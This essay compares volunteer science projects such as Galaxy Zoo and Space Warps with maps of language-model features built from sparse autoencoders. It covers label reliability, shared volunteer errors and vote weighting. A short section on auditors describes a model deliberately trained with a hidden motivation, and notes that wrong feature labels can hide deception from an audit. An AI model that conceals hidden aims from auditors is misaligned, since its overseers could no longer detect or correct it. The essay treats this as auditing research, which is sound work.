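# Volunteer science projects and what they imply for community-built maps of AI model internals

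## Volunteer labelling and maps of AI model internals

Volunteer annotation is the unpaid work of labelling, correcting or building scientific data, usually online and without training in the field. Planetary scientists tried it in 2001, astronomers adopted it on a large scale in 2007, and historians, ecologists and medical researchers followed. Research on artificial intelligence now has a similar task. Researchers can break the internal activity of a language model (a program such as Claude or GPT that produces text piece by piece) into thousands or millions of components, and each component needs a description in words before anyone can do much with it. Public collections of these components and their descriptions, or maps of model internals, now cover dozens of models. One of them, Neuronpedia, began as a game in which volunteers wrote the descriptions, but machines now write most of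 them.

Safety auditors, who examine a model for dangerous behaviour or hidden aims, might want to rely on such a map. Whether they can depends partly on the reliability of data from many contributors, and people running the older volunteer projects have had two decades to learn how such data goes wrong.

### Why scientists asked the public

Amateurs were giving their time to science long before the internet, and the Audubon Society's Christmas Bird Count dates from 1900. SETI@home later used more than a million volunteers' idle computers to search radio data for signals from other civilisations. *Galaxy Zoo* (Fortson, Masters and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes both projects from annotation, because bird counters collect data and SETI@home's volunteers lend computers, while annotators examine existing data and make judgements about it. An early annotation trial called Clickworkers asked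 the public to mark craters in images of Mars. Volunteers identified more than 800,000 craters, but ten years later few scientific results had come from their labels.

Annotation became a serious method because telescopes began producing more images than a small team could sort. Astronomers sort galaxies by shape, mainly into spirals and ellipticals, because the shape reflects a galaxy's history. For decades trained people did this by eye for thousands of galaxies. Then the Sloan Digital Sky Survey produced a main sample of about a million. Kevin Schawinski, a doctoral student at Oxford, inspected 50,000 of them, ten times more than any earlier sample sorted by eye, and this showed that a small team could not sort the rest.

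Software could only partly help. Neural networks could match an expert's classification almost as well as a second expert could, but that was a modest standard, because six experts who classified the same 830 galaxies were unanimous on only 1% of them. Sorting by colour was easier, since most ellipticals look red and most spirals blue, but it would have excluded the galaxies Schawinski wanted, which were ellipticals that still form stars and so look bluer.

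Schawinski and his colleague Chris Lintott estimated how long volunteers would take to look at a million galaxies five times each. They based the estimate on Stardust@home, in which about 20,000 volunteers searched for tracks of interstellar dust in samples from a space mission. If a quarter as many people each looked at one galaxy a day, they could finish in about three years. Galaxy Zoo opened in July 2007, and by the following April volunteers had looked at each of some 900,000 galaxies 38 times on average.

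The platform that grew out of it, Zooniverse, now hosts projects from many fields. Zooniverse's *One BILLION Classifications!* (2026) reports that more than three million people have taken part in over 550 projects, and that their billion answers add up to around 2,000 years of full-time effort. That is about a minute per answer if the years are counted round the clock. Many projects now ask volunteers to review and improve classifications that an algorithm made first, according to the University of Minnesota (2026), which helps run the platform.

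### Features and labels

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can't read concepts from these numbers one at a time, because a typical artificial neuron responds to several unrelated things and a typical concept involves many neurons. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept can't have its own neuron. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units inside the model that become active on some inputs and that researchers try to describe. Ideally, each feature represents a single concept.

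The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small separate network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few features from a large stock. Write x for the activations at one point in the model. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes from x a strength fᵢ for every feature, and nearly all of these strengths are zero. The second half, the decoder, holds a direction dᵢ for every feature and adds the directions up in proportion to their strengths:

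x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a fixed starting point and x̂ is the attempted copy of x. Training minimizes the sum of the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² and a penalty λ(f₁ + f₂ + …) on the total strength, while keeping every direction at length one. The first term pushes the copy towards the original, the second pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Many of the resulting features make sense to people, but this is an empirical finding, since the procedure doesn't take meaning into account. The words for the features are added after training.

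In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). The SAEs' reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the map may miss as much as a third of what went on in that layer. About 65% of the largest SAE's features never became active in a test on ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million that anyone could describe.

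One of those is feature number 31,164,353. When Templeton and colleagues ranked texts by how strongly they activated it, the top texts nearly all referred to the Golden Gate Bridge, so they labelled it "Golden Gate Bridge". A label is a short description of what a feature responds to or does; many papers call it an explanation. The feature also activated on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several other languages, and on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had learned from text alone.

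Texts show only what accompanies a feature, so to find out what it does, the researchers held it at ten times its highest natural strength while the model answered questions. When asked about its physical form, the model would normally reply that it had none. Anthropic reported in a summary of the work that, with the feature amplified, the model instead replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and brought up the bridge in answer to almost any query.

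Even this showpiece has a disputed label. The feature also activates, more weakly, on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader's notes on the paper, objects that the text is unrelated to the bridge most of the time the feature is active, and that naming features after their strongest examples breeds false confidence. Templeton and colleagues had a second model grade about 1,000 activations on how well they fitted the label. The strong ones fitted well and the weaker ones less so, which is compatible with the objection. Templeton and colleagues answer that the strongest activations do most to shape behaviour. That seems a fair defence of the label as a name, but a weaker one if somebody wants to use the feature as a detector, where every activation counts. They also found it harder to measure whether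 the feature activates whenever a text is about the bridge.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats a feature's label as a hypothesis. It classes the evidence for a label as weak if that evidence consists only of selected texts that activate the feature.

Labels also serve as captions in attribution graphs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses these graphs to show which features influence which others as a model produces one output from one prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) includes a graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly naming Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph runs from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from there to features for saying "Austin".

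### Too many features for specialists

There have long been more features than specialists could label by hand. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released SAEs for every layer of five of Google's open models, at three places in each layer, and each SAE has between about 16,000 and a million features. Neuronpedia offers a search over 50 million features and similar items. At one minute a label, one person working forty hours a week would need 400 years to label them all, and each would have only one person's opinion. Galaxy Zoo's first catalogue had at least twenty opinions on every galaxy. Twenty opinions on every item in Neuronpedia's search would total a billion, as many as Zooniverse's volunteers gave to all their projects in nineteen years.

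Unlike the astronomers, who turned to the public, AI researchers have mostly turned to automated labelling, in which one language model writes labels for the features of another. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an open version in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran ten million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they picked forty excerpts of 32 tokens, marked the active tokens and their activation strengths, and had a second model describe the pattern. Finally, they tested whether the description helped a model distinguish excerpts that activate the feature from excerpts that do not. They estimated the cost of writing a million labels at $200.

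Somebody still has to decide which excerpts the labelling model sees. When Paulo and colleagues showed it only the excerpts that activated a feature most strongly, it tended to write crisp labels that missed much of the feature's range. Excerpts drawn evenly across all activation strengths could produce labels too broad to be useful. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on Neuronpedia's blog, say that people also choose the wording of the prompt and the kind of data shown largely by feel. They add that labels from a leading model can be expensive, and that scoring them costs even more.

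Labelling features is only partly like classifying galaxies in a sky survey. Galaxy Zoo volunteers could see a galaxy in one picture and chose from a short list of answers. A feature may be active on thousands of texts, but a labeller sees only a few dozen of them and can write any phrase as the label. Two labellers who agree may therefore use different words, so a project cannot simply count votes. The sky also changes little from year to year, whereas Google had to train new SAEs when it moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3.

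### What an auditor would want

An auditor is often looking for something that does not appear in a model's answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which the company trained a model to have one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. An auditor then had to find the motivation without seeing the training data. The auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time with existing interpretability tools, and between 12% and 15% of the time with a newer tool that turns activations directly into sentences but sometimes invents details.

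A good map of features would let an auditor search for features related to deception or power-seeking, check whether they become active during a test, and amplify them to see how the model's behaviour changes. Templeton and colleagues found such features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is a public demonstration of safety-relevant features in one of Google's models. Attribution graphs might help trace a suspicious answer to its causes, although Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

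A search by label fails, however, if the label is wrong. An empty result doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, because the SAE may have missed it. Anthropic considers it impractical to find a full set of features with the methods of 2024, since this would take far more computation than training the model did. Templeton and colleagues also warn that a model with a feature for lying may not be disposed to lie. An auditor would therefore want each label to carry its provenance, the record of who or what made it, when, by which method and on what evidence.

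### Four questions for every case

Every project that collects data from many contributors needs a way to catch errors. Asking several people the same question helps when they make different mistakes, but does little when most of them make the same one. A project also has to give people a reason to contribute, which may or may not encourage them to provide good data.

Someone also has to pay for a collection over the years, since users need it long after its launch. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* presents the team's maps for others to use and mentions in the same summary that the team had given fundamental research on tools like SAEs a lower priority.

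The fourth question is whose errors and interests shape the result. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) plotted 16,384 features of a Google model and found that many related to programming, probably because the training text contained so much code. Commercial interests also have an effect. Templeton and colleagues left the size of Claude 3 Sonnet out of their paper for safety and competitive reasons.

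Galaxy Zoo is the first case. Space Warps and Gravity Spy follow, and both weight each volunteer's answers by that person's record. Space Warps searches for galaxies that bend light, and Gravity Spy classifies noise in data from gravitational-wave detectors. Zooniverse as a whole comes next, then Foldit, a competitive game about the shapes of proteins, and FlyWire, a shared wiring map of a fly's brain. Gene Ontology, UniProt and ClinVar are databases that state the evidence for what they record about genes, proteins and genetic variants. Zooniverse appears again in a further discussion of money, alongside three biology projects: TAIR and FlyBase, which hold data on a small plant and on fruit flies, and CASP, a recurring test of protein-structure prediction. Neuronpedia comes last.

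## Galaxy Zoo: votes on galaxies and errors that volunteers share

Galaxy Zoo's website showed visitors one galaxy at a time and asked them to click one of six buttons: elliptical galaxy, clockwise spiral, anticlockwise spiral, other spiral (such as one seen from the edge), merger, and star or don't know. The site picked each galaxy at random from 893,212 objects in the Sloan survey, so visitors could not choose which ones to classify. Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008) report in *The large-scale spin statistics of spiral galaxies* that 85,276 people had cast more than 36 million votes by 28 November 2007. They kept only each person's first vote on a galaxy, which removed about 5% of the votes, most of them probably double clicks. Astronomers then had to turn the remaining votes on each galaxy into one answer.

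### Thresholds and what they cost

The project's basic measure is the vote fraction, the share of volunteers who gave a particular answer for one galaxy. If 34 of 40 people call a galaxy elliptical, its elliptical vote fraction is 85%. The astronomers called a classification "clean" if one answer had at least 80% of the vote, and "superclean" at 95%.

Careless clicking rarely produces agreement like this. If ten people pressed the six buttons at random, eight of them would hit the same one roughly once in ten thousand tries. But that calculation assumes people make mistakes independently, which they don't if the picture is misleading.

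A stricter threshold also costs data. Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2010), in *Galaxy Zoo 1*, worked out how much:

| Share of the vote required | Galaxies left unclassified | Galaxies misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 19% |
| 60% | 33% | 10% |
| 80% | 60% | 3% |
| 95% | 88% | 0% |

"Misclassified" here covers only galaxies that count as elliptical on the raw votes but as spiral after a statistical correction for distance, so the zero in the last row doesn't rule out other errors. Moving from 60% to 80% removes most misclassifications but leaves three galaxies in five without a type. Lintott and colleagues call the choice of 80% somewhat arbitrary.

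The right threshold also depends on the type of galaxy. Another team found that every galaxy with at least 40% of its votes for "merger" was a merger, so an 80% threshold would have excluded some mergers. For this reason the catalogue gives all the vote fractions for every galaxy as well as a list of types. An astronomer who needs a few spirals for a telescope proposal, and needs to be sure they are spirals, can require 95% of the votes, while one who needs to count every galaxy can treat the fractions as probabilities.

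Land and colleagues also tried weighting some volunteers' votes more heavily than others'. Everyone started with a weight of 1. The team calculated each galaxy's vote fractions, raised the weight of people who tended to agree with the majority, lowered the weight of people who did not, and repeated this until the weights settled. The classifications barely changed, so they went back to equal votes. They also noted that the method assumes the majority is right, so it may penalize a volunteer who is more careful than most. Space Warps and Gravity Spy avoid this problem by scoring volunteers on items with known answers.

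Later phases of Galaxy Zoo did reduce the weight of the least consistent volunteers. In the phase that used Hubble Space Telescope images, 95% of volunteers kept full weight and the bottom 1% had almost none, as Willett, Galloway and colleagues (2016) explain in *Galaxy Zoo: Morphological Classifications for 120,000 Galaxies in HST Legacy Imaging*. This filtered out random and malicious clicking but again had little effect on the overall results.

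### Too many anticlockwise spirals

A spiral galaxy's arms nearly always trail behind its rotation, so their shape shows which way it turns. Whether it appears to turn clockwise or anticlockwise depends on which side we see it from. If the universe has no preferred direction, clockwise and anticlockwise spirals should be equally common as seen from Earth. The physicist Michael Longo had already reported in 2007 that they were not, after sorting about 2,800 Sloan galaxies by eye.

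Galaxy Zoo's clean sample contained 18,471 anticlockwise spirals and 17,100 clockwise ones. That gap is more than seven standard deviations from an even split, which practically rules out chance. Land and colleagues first suspected that the volunteers were biased, rather than that the universe had more anticlockwise spirals. The excess was about the same at every distance, although different physical processes dominate at different distances. It was also slightly larger among the raw votes than among the clean galaxies, whereas unbiased votes should have given the same proportion in both. A few rogue users could not explain the excess, because users in general clicked the anticlockwise button more often.

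The team tested this suspicion with mirror images. Mirroring makes a clockwise spiral look anticlockwise, so a real excess of one direction would become an excess of the other, while an excess caused by volunteers' bias would keep its direction. The team took all the galaxies that were superclean in early September 2007 and a random 5% of the rest, 91,303 in total. They added three altered versions of each to the site, one mirrored vertically, one mirrored diagonally, and one changed only to greyscale. They used the greyscale versions as the unmirrored comparison, instead of the original votes, because volunteers' behaviour drifted from month to month, especially when a newsletter brought many people to the site.

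Mirroring the pictures did not reverse the anticlockwise excess. On average, unmirrored pictures got 6.0% of their votes for anticlockwise and 5.5% for clockwise, and mirrored pictures got 5.9% and 5.6%. In a random sample, 923 galaxies passed the 80% threshold as anticlockwise and 839 as clockwise when unmirrored, compared with 905 and 864 when mirrored. When the team counted only galaxies that passed both before and after mirroring, there were 739 of each.

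The exact tie is partly luck, since chance alone would typically separate two such counts by a few dozen. The vote shares better show how large a difference the test could exclude. With 95% confidence, the true difference between the two kinds is less than 2.1% of their sum, compared with 3.9% in the original clean sample. So bias explains at least a good part of the excess and could explain all of it, but the test does not rule out a small real excess.

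Land and colleagues could not tell whether the bias came from human vision or from the design of the page, such as the position of the buttons. It made anticlockwise spirals slightly more likely to reach the threshold of 80% of the vote. The team doesn't think it gave individual spirals the wrong direction, since some 35 strangers would have had to press the same wrong button. They compensated by lowering the clockwise threshold to 78%, which gave 18,467 clockwise spirals and 18,471 anticlockwise.

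Because they had chosen the new threshold to even out the totals, the totals could no longer show whether the universe is balanced. They could still ask whether one kind is more common in one part of the sky. In simplified form, their model for the chance that a galaxy is clockwise is

P(clockwise) = 0.5 + M + D cos θ

where θ is the angle between the galaxy and some axis through the sky. M is a preference that is the same everywhere, as a volunteer bias would be, and D is a preference that changes sign from one side of the sky to the other. The best value of D was close to zero, and with 95% confidence it was below 0.018. Longo's galaxies did show an axis when the team left M out of the model, but the evidence for it faded once they put M in. With data from only part of the sky, a general bias and an axis are hard to tell apart.

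As a side effect, the spiral buttons received about 3% fewer votes during the test, and Lintott and colleagues think that volunteers became slightly more careful. They compare this with the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently because somebody is studying them. The comparison between mirrored and greyscale pictures is still valid, because volunteers saw both during the same weeks, but the team kept the study's votes out of the main data and published them separately.

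### Where the extra votes came from

The mirror test showed that volunteers had a bias, but not how it worked, and it covered only a tenth of the catalogue. Hayes, Davis and Silva (2016), in *On the nature and correction of the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy winding*, examined 458,012 galaxies large enough to show arms. They found that volunteers almost never disagreed about direction. When only some people saw an anticlockwise spiral, the rest had nearly always chosen "elliptical" or "edge-on". The extra anticlockwise votes therefore came from galaxies with indistinct arms, which people were slightly more likely to recognize as spirals if the arms wound anticlockwise.

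To check this, Hayes and colleagues separated two jobs that volunteers had done with a single click: deciding which galaxies are spirals and judging their direction. For direction they used SpArcFiRe, a program that traces spiral arms. On 29,250 clear spirals, it reversed its answer for the mirror image in all but five cases. To pick out the spirals, they trained a classifier on the volunteers' votes, but gave it only measurements that should carry no information about direction. They confirmed that a classifier with these measurements could guess the direction no better than a coin. They then compared all four combinations. These are the counts when a galaxy needs a spiral score above one half:

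| Who picked the spirals | Who judged direction | Anticlockwise | Clockwise | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Volunteers | 25,625 | 24,572 | 4.7 |
| Volunteers | SpArcFiRe | 25,417 | 24,780 | 2.8 |
| Classifier | Volunteers | 19,829 | 19,743 | 0.4 |
| Classifier | SpArcFiRe | 19,800 | 19,772 | 0.1 |

An excess remains when a program replaces the volunteers' judgement of direction, but it disappears when a program chooses the galaxies, even if volunteers still judge direction. An astronomer who uses the spiral votes to choose which galaxies to study could therefore end up with a biased sample without ever using the direction votes. Hayes and colleagues did not correct the catalogue itself, which would have required adjusting all six vote fractions for each galaxy because the surplus votes belonged to other answers.

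### A dispute that continues

Lior Shamir of Kansas State University has argued for more than a decade that part of the asymmetry is real. McAdam and Shamir (2023), in *Reanalysis of the spin direction distribution of Galaxy Zoo SDSS spiral galaxies*, accept that the mirror test exposed a bias but interpret its results differently. They compare the votes for one button before and after mirroring, so that the volunteers' preference for that button cancels out. The anticlockwise button got 6.032% of the votes on unmirrored pictures and 5.942% on mirrored ones, where it marks galaxies that are really clockwise. By this measure, anticlockwise galaxies are 1.5% more common, and the clockwise button gives about 2%. McAdam and Shamir acknowledge that neither figure is statistically significant and suggest that the sample was too small. Their interpretation is compatible with Land and colleagues'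 upper limit, but the figures are weak evidence of a real excess because chance could easily produce them.

McAdam and Shamir make a more interesting objection to Hayes and colleagues, who removed every measurement connected with direction. If galaxies that turn in opposite directions really do differ in brightness or colour, this could have removed a real signal along with the bias. So McAdam and Shamir ran SpArcFiRe on Galaxy Zoo's pictures without selecting spirals first. They counted 135,897 anticlockwise galaxies and 135,166 clockwise ones, and chance would produce an anticlockwise lead of that size about 8% of the time. They also looked for an axis across the sky and reported signals of between 2.3 and 4.0 standard deviations. But SpArcFiRe is a rough tool for this, and it got the direction wrong for about 15% of the 322 galaxies they checked by eye.

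Patel and Desmond (2024), in *No evidence for anisotropy in galaxy spin directions*, reanalysed seven public datasets, including McAdam and Shamir's. They accepted every recorded direction and questioned only the statistics. For each dataset, they made 50,000 imitations with the galaxies in the same places but with random spin directions, and measured how often the imitations were as lopsided as the real data. Anyone who tries many possible axes will find one that looks special, so they searched the imitations in the same way. All seven datasets were consistent with no preferred direction to within three standard deviations. Patel and Desmond attribute the contrary findings to ad hoc or biased statistics, and say that errors in the recorded directions would be more likely to create a false axis than to hide a real one.

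Shamir replied in *Reproducible empirical evidence of cosmological-scale asymmetry in galaxy spin directions* (2024), and a similar exchange followed over images from Hyper Suprime-Cam, a camera on the Subaru telescope. In *Symmetry in Hyper Suprime-Cam galaxy spin directions* (2024), Stiskalek and Desmond found neither an axis nor an overall preference for one spin direction. Shamir objected in *Asymmetry in the distribution of HSC galaxy spin directions* (2024) that their method misses a significant difference between the 6,630 galaxies spinning one way and the 6,847 spinning the other. Chance would produce a gap like that about 3% of the time, so it is weak evidence for abandoning a basic assumption of cosmology.

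In images from the James Webb Space Telescope, *The distribution of galaxy rotation in JWST Advanced Deep Extragalactic Survey* (Shamir, 2025) reports 158 clockwise and 105 anticlockwise galaxies in one small field, a split with a probability of about 0.0007 if directions are random. A program judged the directions, and its answers reversed exactly when Shamir mirrored the field. The result is striking, but it rests on 263 galaxies in a single field, and the counts in another Webb field were 21 and 19. Shamir also acknowledges that the cause may be the physics of rotating galaxies rather than the structure of the universe.

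Both sides accept that volunteers were biased when classifying the Sloan galaxies, but they disagree about whether there is also a smaller, real excess. Galaxy Zoo's votes are poorly suited to settling this because the volunteers' bias was several times larger than the disputed effect.

### Distant spirals that look smooth

A larger error in Galaxy Zoo came from the images rather than the volunteers. A distant galaxy looks smaller and fainter than a near one, and its spiral arms may blur away. Volunteers then see a smooth blob and reasonably call it elliptical, as professional astronomers would from the same picture. Because volunteers often agree on this wrong label, a high vote fraction offers little protection against the error.

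Lintott and colleagues corrected the votes with a method that Steven Bamford and others developed in 2009. It measures distance by redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light by the expansion of the universe. The method assumes that galaxies of the same true brightness and size have the same mix of types throughout the survey, so any apparent increase in the proportion of ellipticals with distance must come from the images rather than the galaxies.

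The astronomers first sort the galaxies into groups with similar brightness, physical size and redshift. For each combination of brightness and size, they find the nearest group with at least 30 galaxies and take its ratio of ellipticals to spirals as the true one. They then fit a smooth curve through these ratios to get a baseline. The correction for any other group is

C = log₁₀(raw ratio ÷ baseline ratio)

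where the raw ratio is the number of ellipticals per spiral according to the votes. Finally, they take each galaxy in the group and divide the ratio of its own elliptical votes to its spiral votes by 10 to the power C.

Suppose nearby galaxies of a given brightness and size include one elliptical for every spiral, but the votes for a distant group give two ellipticals per spiral. Then C is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3. A galaxy in that group with 60% of its votes for elliptical and 30% for spiral has a ratio of 2. Dividing by 10 to the power 0.3 gives a ratio of about 1, so both vote fractions end up near 45%. The correction moves the galaxy from probably elliptical to undecided without any new votes.

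The example also shows the method's main limitation, which is that C describes a group and so can be right on average but wrong for a particular galaxy. A true elliptical in the distant group gets the same correction as a spiral whose arms have faded. The method also requires a redshift, which astronomers did not have for every galaxy. If the true mixture of types changes with distance, the correction will hide some of that change. Finally, the method treats the nearby sample as correct, so any errors volunteers make on near, bright galaxies become part of the baseline.

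Galaxy Zoo 2 opened in 2009 and replaced the six buttons with a tree of eleven questions. Volunteers first said whether a galaxy was smooth or had features such as a disk, and their answer determined the next question. They might be asked to count spiral arms, but they were not asked which way the arms turned. Willett, Lintott and colleagues (2013) report in *Galaxy Zoo 2* that at least 90% of the classifications agreed with those of professional astronomers. This is reassuring about the volunteers, but the professionals had also worked from Sloan pictures, so the comparison could not reveal errors caused by the pictures.

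Hart, Bamford and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing the demographics of spiral arm number*, found that the older correction got the average vote fraction about right but distorted the spread, leaving too many distant galaxies in the middle of the range and too few near 0 or 1. Anyone who applied a threshold to the corrected fractions would still find fewer spirals at greater distances.

Their alternative matches distant galaxies to similar nearby ones by rank. For example, if a distant galaxy's vote fraction for features is 0.18, higher than for about 80% of similar galaxies at its distance, the method raises it to 0.65, the fraction for the similar nearby galaxy at the same rank. This keeps the share of galaxies above a given vote fraction roughly constant with distance. The method still relies on the nearby sample, and it can't correct a galaxy that received no votes for features, because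 there is no evidence to scale up.

### A test with galaxies whose shape was known

Even the assumption of a constant mixture failed for the Hubble telescope's pictures. Some of these galaxies are so distant that their light left them when the universe was less than half its present age, and astronomers expect real differences between galaxies then and now. A correction that forced the distant sample to look like the nearby one would have removed the differences they wanted to study.

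Willett, Galloway and colleagues therefore took detailed Sloan survey images of 288 nearby galaxies and used software to dim and blur them, simulating how Hubble would see the galaxies from much farther away. Volunteers classified these alongside the real images. Since the team knew what each galaxy looked like up close, they could see how the votes changed as detail disappeared. For one galaxy, the share of votes for features fell from 90% to 22.5% as its image lost detail.

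The team compared each vote fraction with the fraction for the same galaxy at the smallest simulated distance, a redshift of 0.3. They could recover this value for 49% of the 3,449 test pictures they analysed. For another 49%, the observed vote fraction was only a lower limit, because a low vote for features could mean either a truly smooth galaxy or a disk that had faded from view. They had too few examples for the remaining 2%.

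This is a better test than comparing groups, because it follows individual galaxies and shows where no correction is possible. But the answers it treats as true are still volunteers' judgments of clearer pictures, so it can't detect a bias that affects clear and blurred pictures alike. Its coverage was also limited, because the team had either no redshift or too few comparable test pictures for more than half of the real galaxies beyond a redshift of 0.3. They corrected answers only to the opening question about features, because too few volunteers had reached the later ones.

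### Classifiers trained on votes

Software now classifies most new galaxies by predicting how volunteers would answer. Galaxy Zoo's page of data releases describes a series of neural networks trained on the volunteers' votes, which the project shares with their code under the name Zoobot. One of its catalogues covers 8.67 million galaxies, nearly ten times as many as volunteers classified in the original project. The networks' predicted vote fractions are typically within 5 to 10 percentage points of the real ones.

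In 2025 the project released a catalogue of 378,000 galaxies from Euclid, a European space telescope. The networks learned first from all the labels Galaxy Zoo had collected by then, and then from volunteers' answers about early Euclid pictures. Another release, Cosmic Dawn, covers more than 41,000 galaxies in a region that Euclid also observes. Volunteers and Zoobot took turns working on it through active learning, in which people usually label the pictures most useful for training the network. The release includes both the volunteers' classifications and Zoobot's predictions, so that users can tell them apart. It also led to the discovery of 51 gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose mass bends the light of galaxies behind them.

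Galaxy Zoo reports that an earlier set of these networks was 99% accurate on every question when tested on galaxies about which volunteers were confident. The test treated the volunteers' answers as correct, so the figure shows how well the networks imitate people. If most volunteers call a faded spiral smooth, a network that does the same will score as correct. Hart and colleagues note that faint features are hard to detect by any method, visual or automated.

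Hayes and colleagues had already encountered this problem with their own classifier. Its typical error in predicting the volunteers' votes was 0.137, while the winner of a public contest to predict Galaxy Zoo votes had achieved 0.07. They were not surprised, because the winner had not tried to remove human bias and could therefore reproduce the votes more exactly. A classifier may score better partly because it copies more of the volunteers' mistakes.

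## Space Warps and Gravity Spy: weighing each volunteer's answer

Galaxy Zoo weighted volunteers by their agreement with the majority. Space Warps and Gravity Spy instead mix the real images with known-answer items, which are test images with an established correct answer.

Space Warps volunteers look for gravitational lenses, which can make an object behind them appear as arcs, rings or several copies. Astronomers use lenses to measure how mass is distributed and to magnify very distant objects, but lenses are rare. *Space Warps* (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015) describes the first search, which covered 160 square degrees of sky photographed by the Canada-France-Hawaii Telescope. The team cut the pictures into about 430,000 overlapping tiles and expected perhaps 100 lenses among them. If people wrongly marked a lens on just 1% of the empty tiles, the false marks would outnumber the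 lenses by more than forty to one.

### Tests among the real images

At first, two in every five images were tests. Half of the tests contained a simulated lens, which the team made by adding computed arcs to a galaxy in a real tile. The other half were real tiles in which experts had found no lens. Volunteers knew that some images were tests but not which ones, and a message after each test showed whether they had been right. To get credit for a simulated lens, they had to click on the arc.

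The share of tests fell in steps to one in ten and stayed there, partly to keep people alert. In their first 60 images, volunteers saw on average about nine simulated lenses and nine known empty tiles. Lenses are far rarer in the real sky, so the site displayed the current rate of simulations to keep people from expecting too many real ones.

The software used the test results to fill in a two-by-two table for each volunteer. The table for somebody fairly good might look like this:

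| | Image contains a lens | Image contains no lens |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer says yes | 80% (hit rate) | 10% (false-alarm rate) |
| Volunteer says no | 20% | 90% |

Every volunteer started with 50% in all four boxes, which gives a vote no weight. The software then replaced these figures with the volunteer's actual record, allowing for uncertainty when that record was short. A volunteer who was always wrong would be as useful as one who was always right, because the software would count each answer as its opposite.

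### From votes to a probability

Each new tile started with a probability of 0.0002 of containing a lens. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that there is a lens divided by the probability that there is not. By Bayes' theorem, each vote changes the odds as follows:

after a yes: new odds = old odds × hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate

after a no: new odds = old odds × (1 − hit rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)

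For the volunteer in the table, a yes multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.1, or 8, and a no multiplies them by 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22. If several volunteers with this record all say yes, the probability of a lens rises like this:

| Yes votes | Probability of a lens |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.0016 |
| 2 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.98 |

The team set the threshold for a candidate at 0.95, so the sixth yes would be enough. The threshold for rejecting a tile was one in ten million, and six noes in a row would take a tile below it. The software then retired the tile and replaced it on the site with a new one. Real tiles collected mixed votes from people of varying ability and typically needed about ten votes to reach either threshold.

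The volunteer in this example is more skilled than most. Marshall and colleagues define skill as the information, in bits, that one vote should provide about an image with an even chance of containing a lens. A perfect volunteer scores 1 and somebody who guesses scores 0. This volunteer would score about 0.4, but the average in the first stage of the search was 0.04. That average includes many people who left before they had seen enough tests for the software to move their scores far from zero.

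### What the first search achieved

About 37,000 people gave 11 million answers over eight months, though 3.7 million would have been enough. The software retired tiles only once a night, so many kept collecting votes they no longer needed. This first stage left 3,381 tiles. About 2,000 volunteers then examined them more slowly in a second stage with harder tests, including fainter simulated lenses and look-alikes that had passed the first stage.

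Astronomers judge a lens search by its completeness, the share of lenses it finds, and its purity, the share of its selections that are lenses. In the first stage, volunteers found 94% of the simulated lenses, and the team estimated a purity of 15%. On the test images, the second stage could reach 100% purity at just under 90% completeness. But those tests included only 201 known non-lenses, so a false-alarm rate of around 1% could have gone undetected. For the final sample, Marshall and colleagues more cautiously estimate over 90% completeness and 30% purity.

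Weighting made a large difference. When the team reran the analysis and assigned every volunteer the same fixed reliability, the system never found 80% of the simulated lenses in the first stage, or 60% in the second. Galaxy Zoo had gained almost nothing from weighting, but it had 38 votes per galaxy, so one poor vote mattered less. Its weights were also based on agreement among volunteers rather than on tests.

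### When volunteers make the same mistake

Multiplying the odds vote by vote assumes that volunteers make their mistakes independently. Suppose that one tile in a thousand shows a look-alike, such as a spiral galaxy with blue arms, and that 80% of volunteers mistake it for a lens. Look-alikes are so rare that each volunteer's overall false-alarm rate stays at about 10%, so the software still calculates a 98% probability of a lens after six yeses. But volunteers say yes to look-alikes as often as to lenses, and look-alikes are five times as common. The true probability is therefore about 17%, and more votes won't raise it.

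Something similar seems to have happened in the real search. All 3,381 tiles that passed the first stage had a calculated probability above 0.95. If those probabilities had been right, more than 3,200 tiles would have contained lenses, about thirty times the 100 or so the team expected in the whole survey. Even the estimated purity of 15% looks too high, since 100 lenses would be only 3% of the tiles.

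The choice of tests helps explain the surplus. Marshall and colleagues had kept anything resembling a lens out of the first stage's empty test images, so they measured false-alarm rates on easy cases. They expected some look-alikes to get through. Volunteers could also read each other's comments on a tile before answering, which makes shared mistakes more likely. The calculated probabilities were still useful for choosing which tiles to re-examine, but an astronomer could not treat them as the actual chance that a tile contained a lens.

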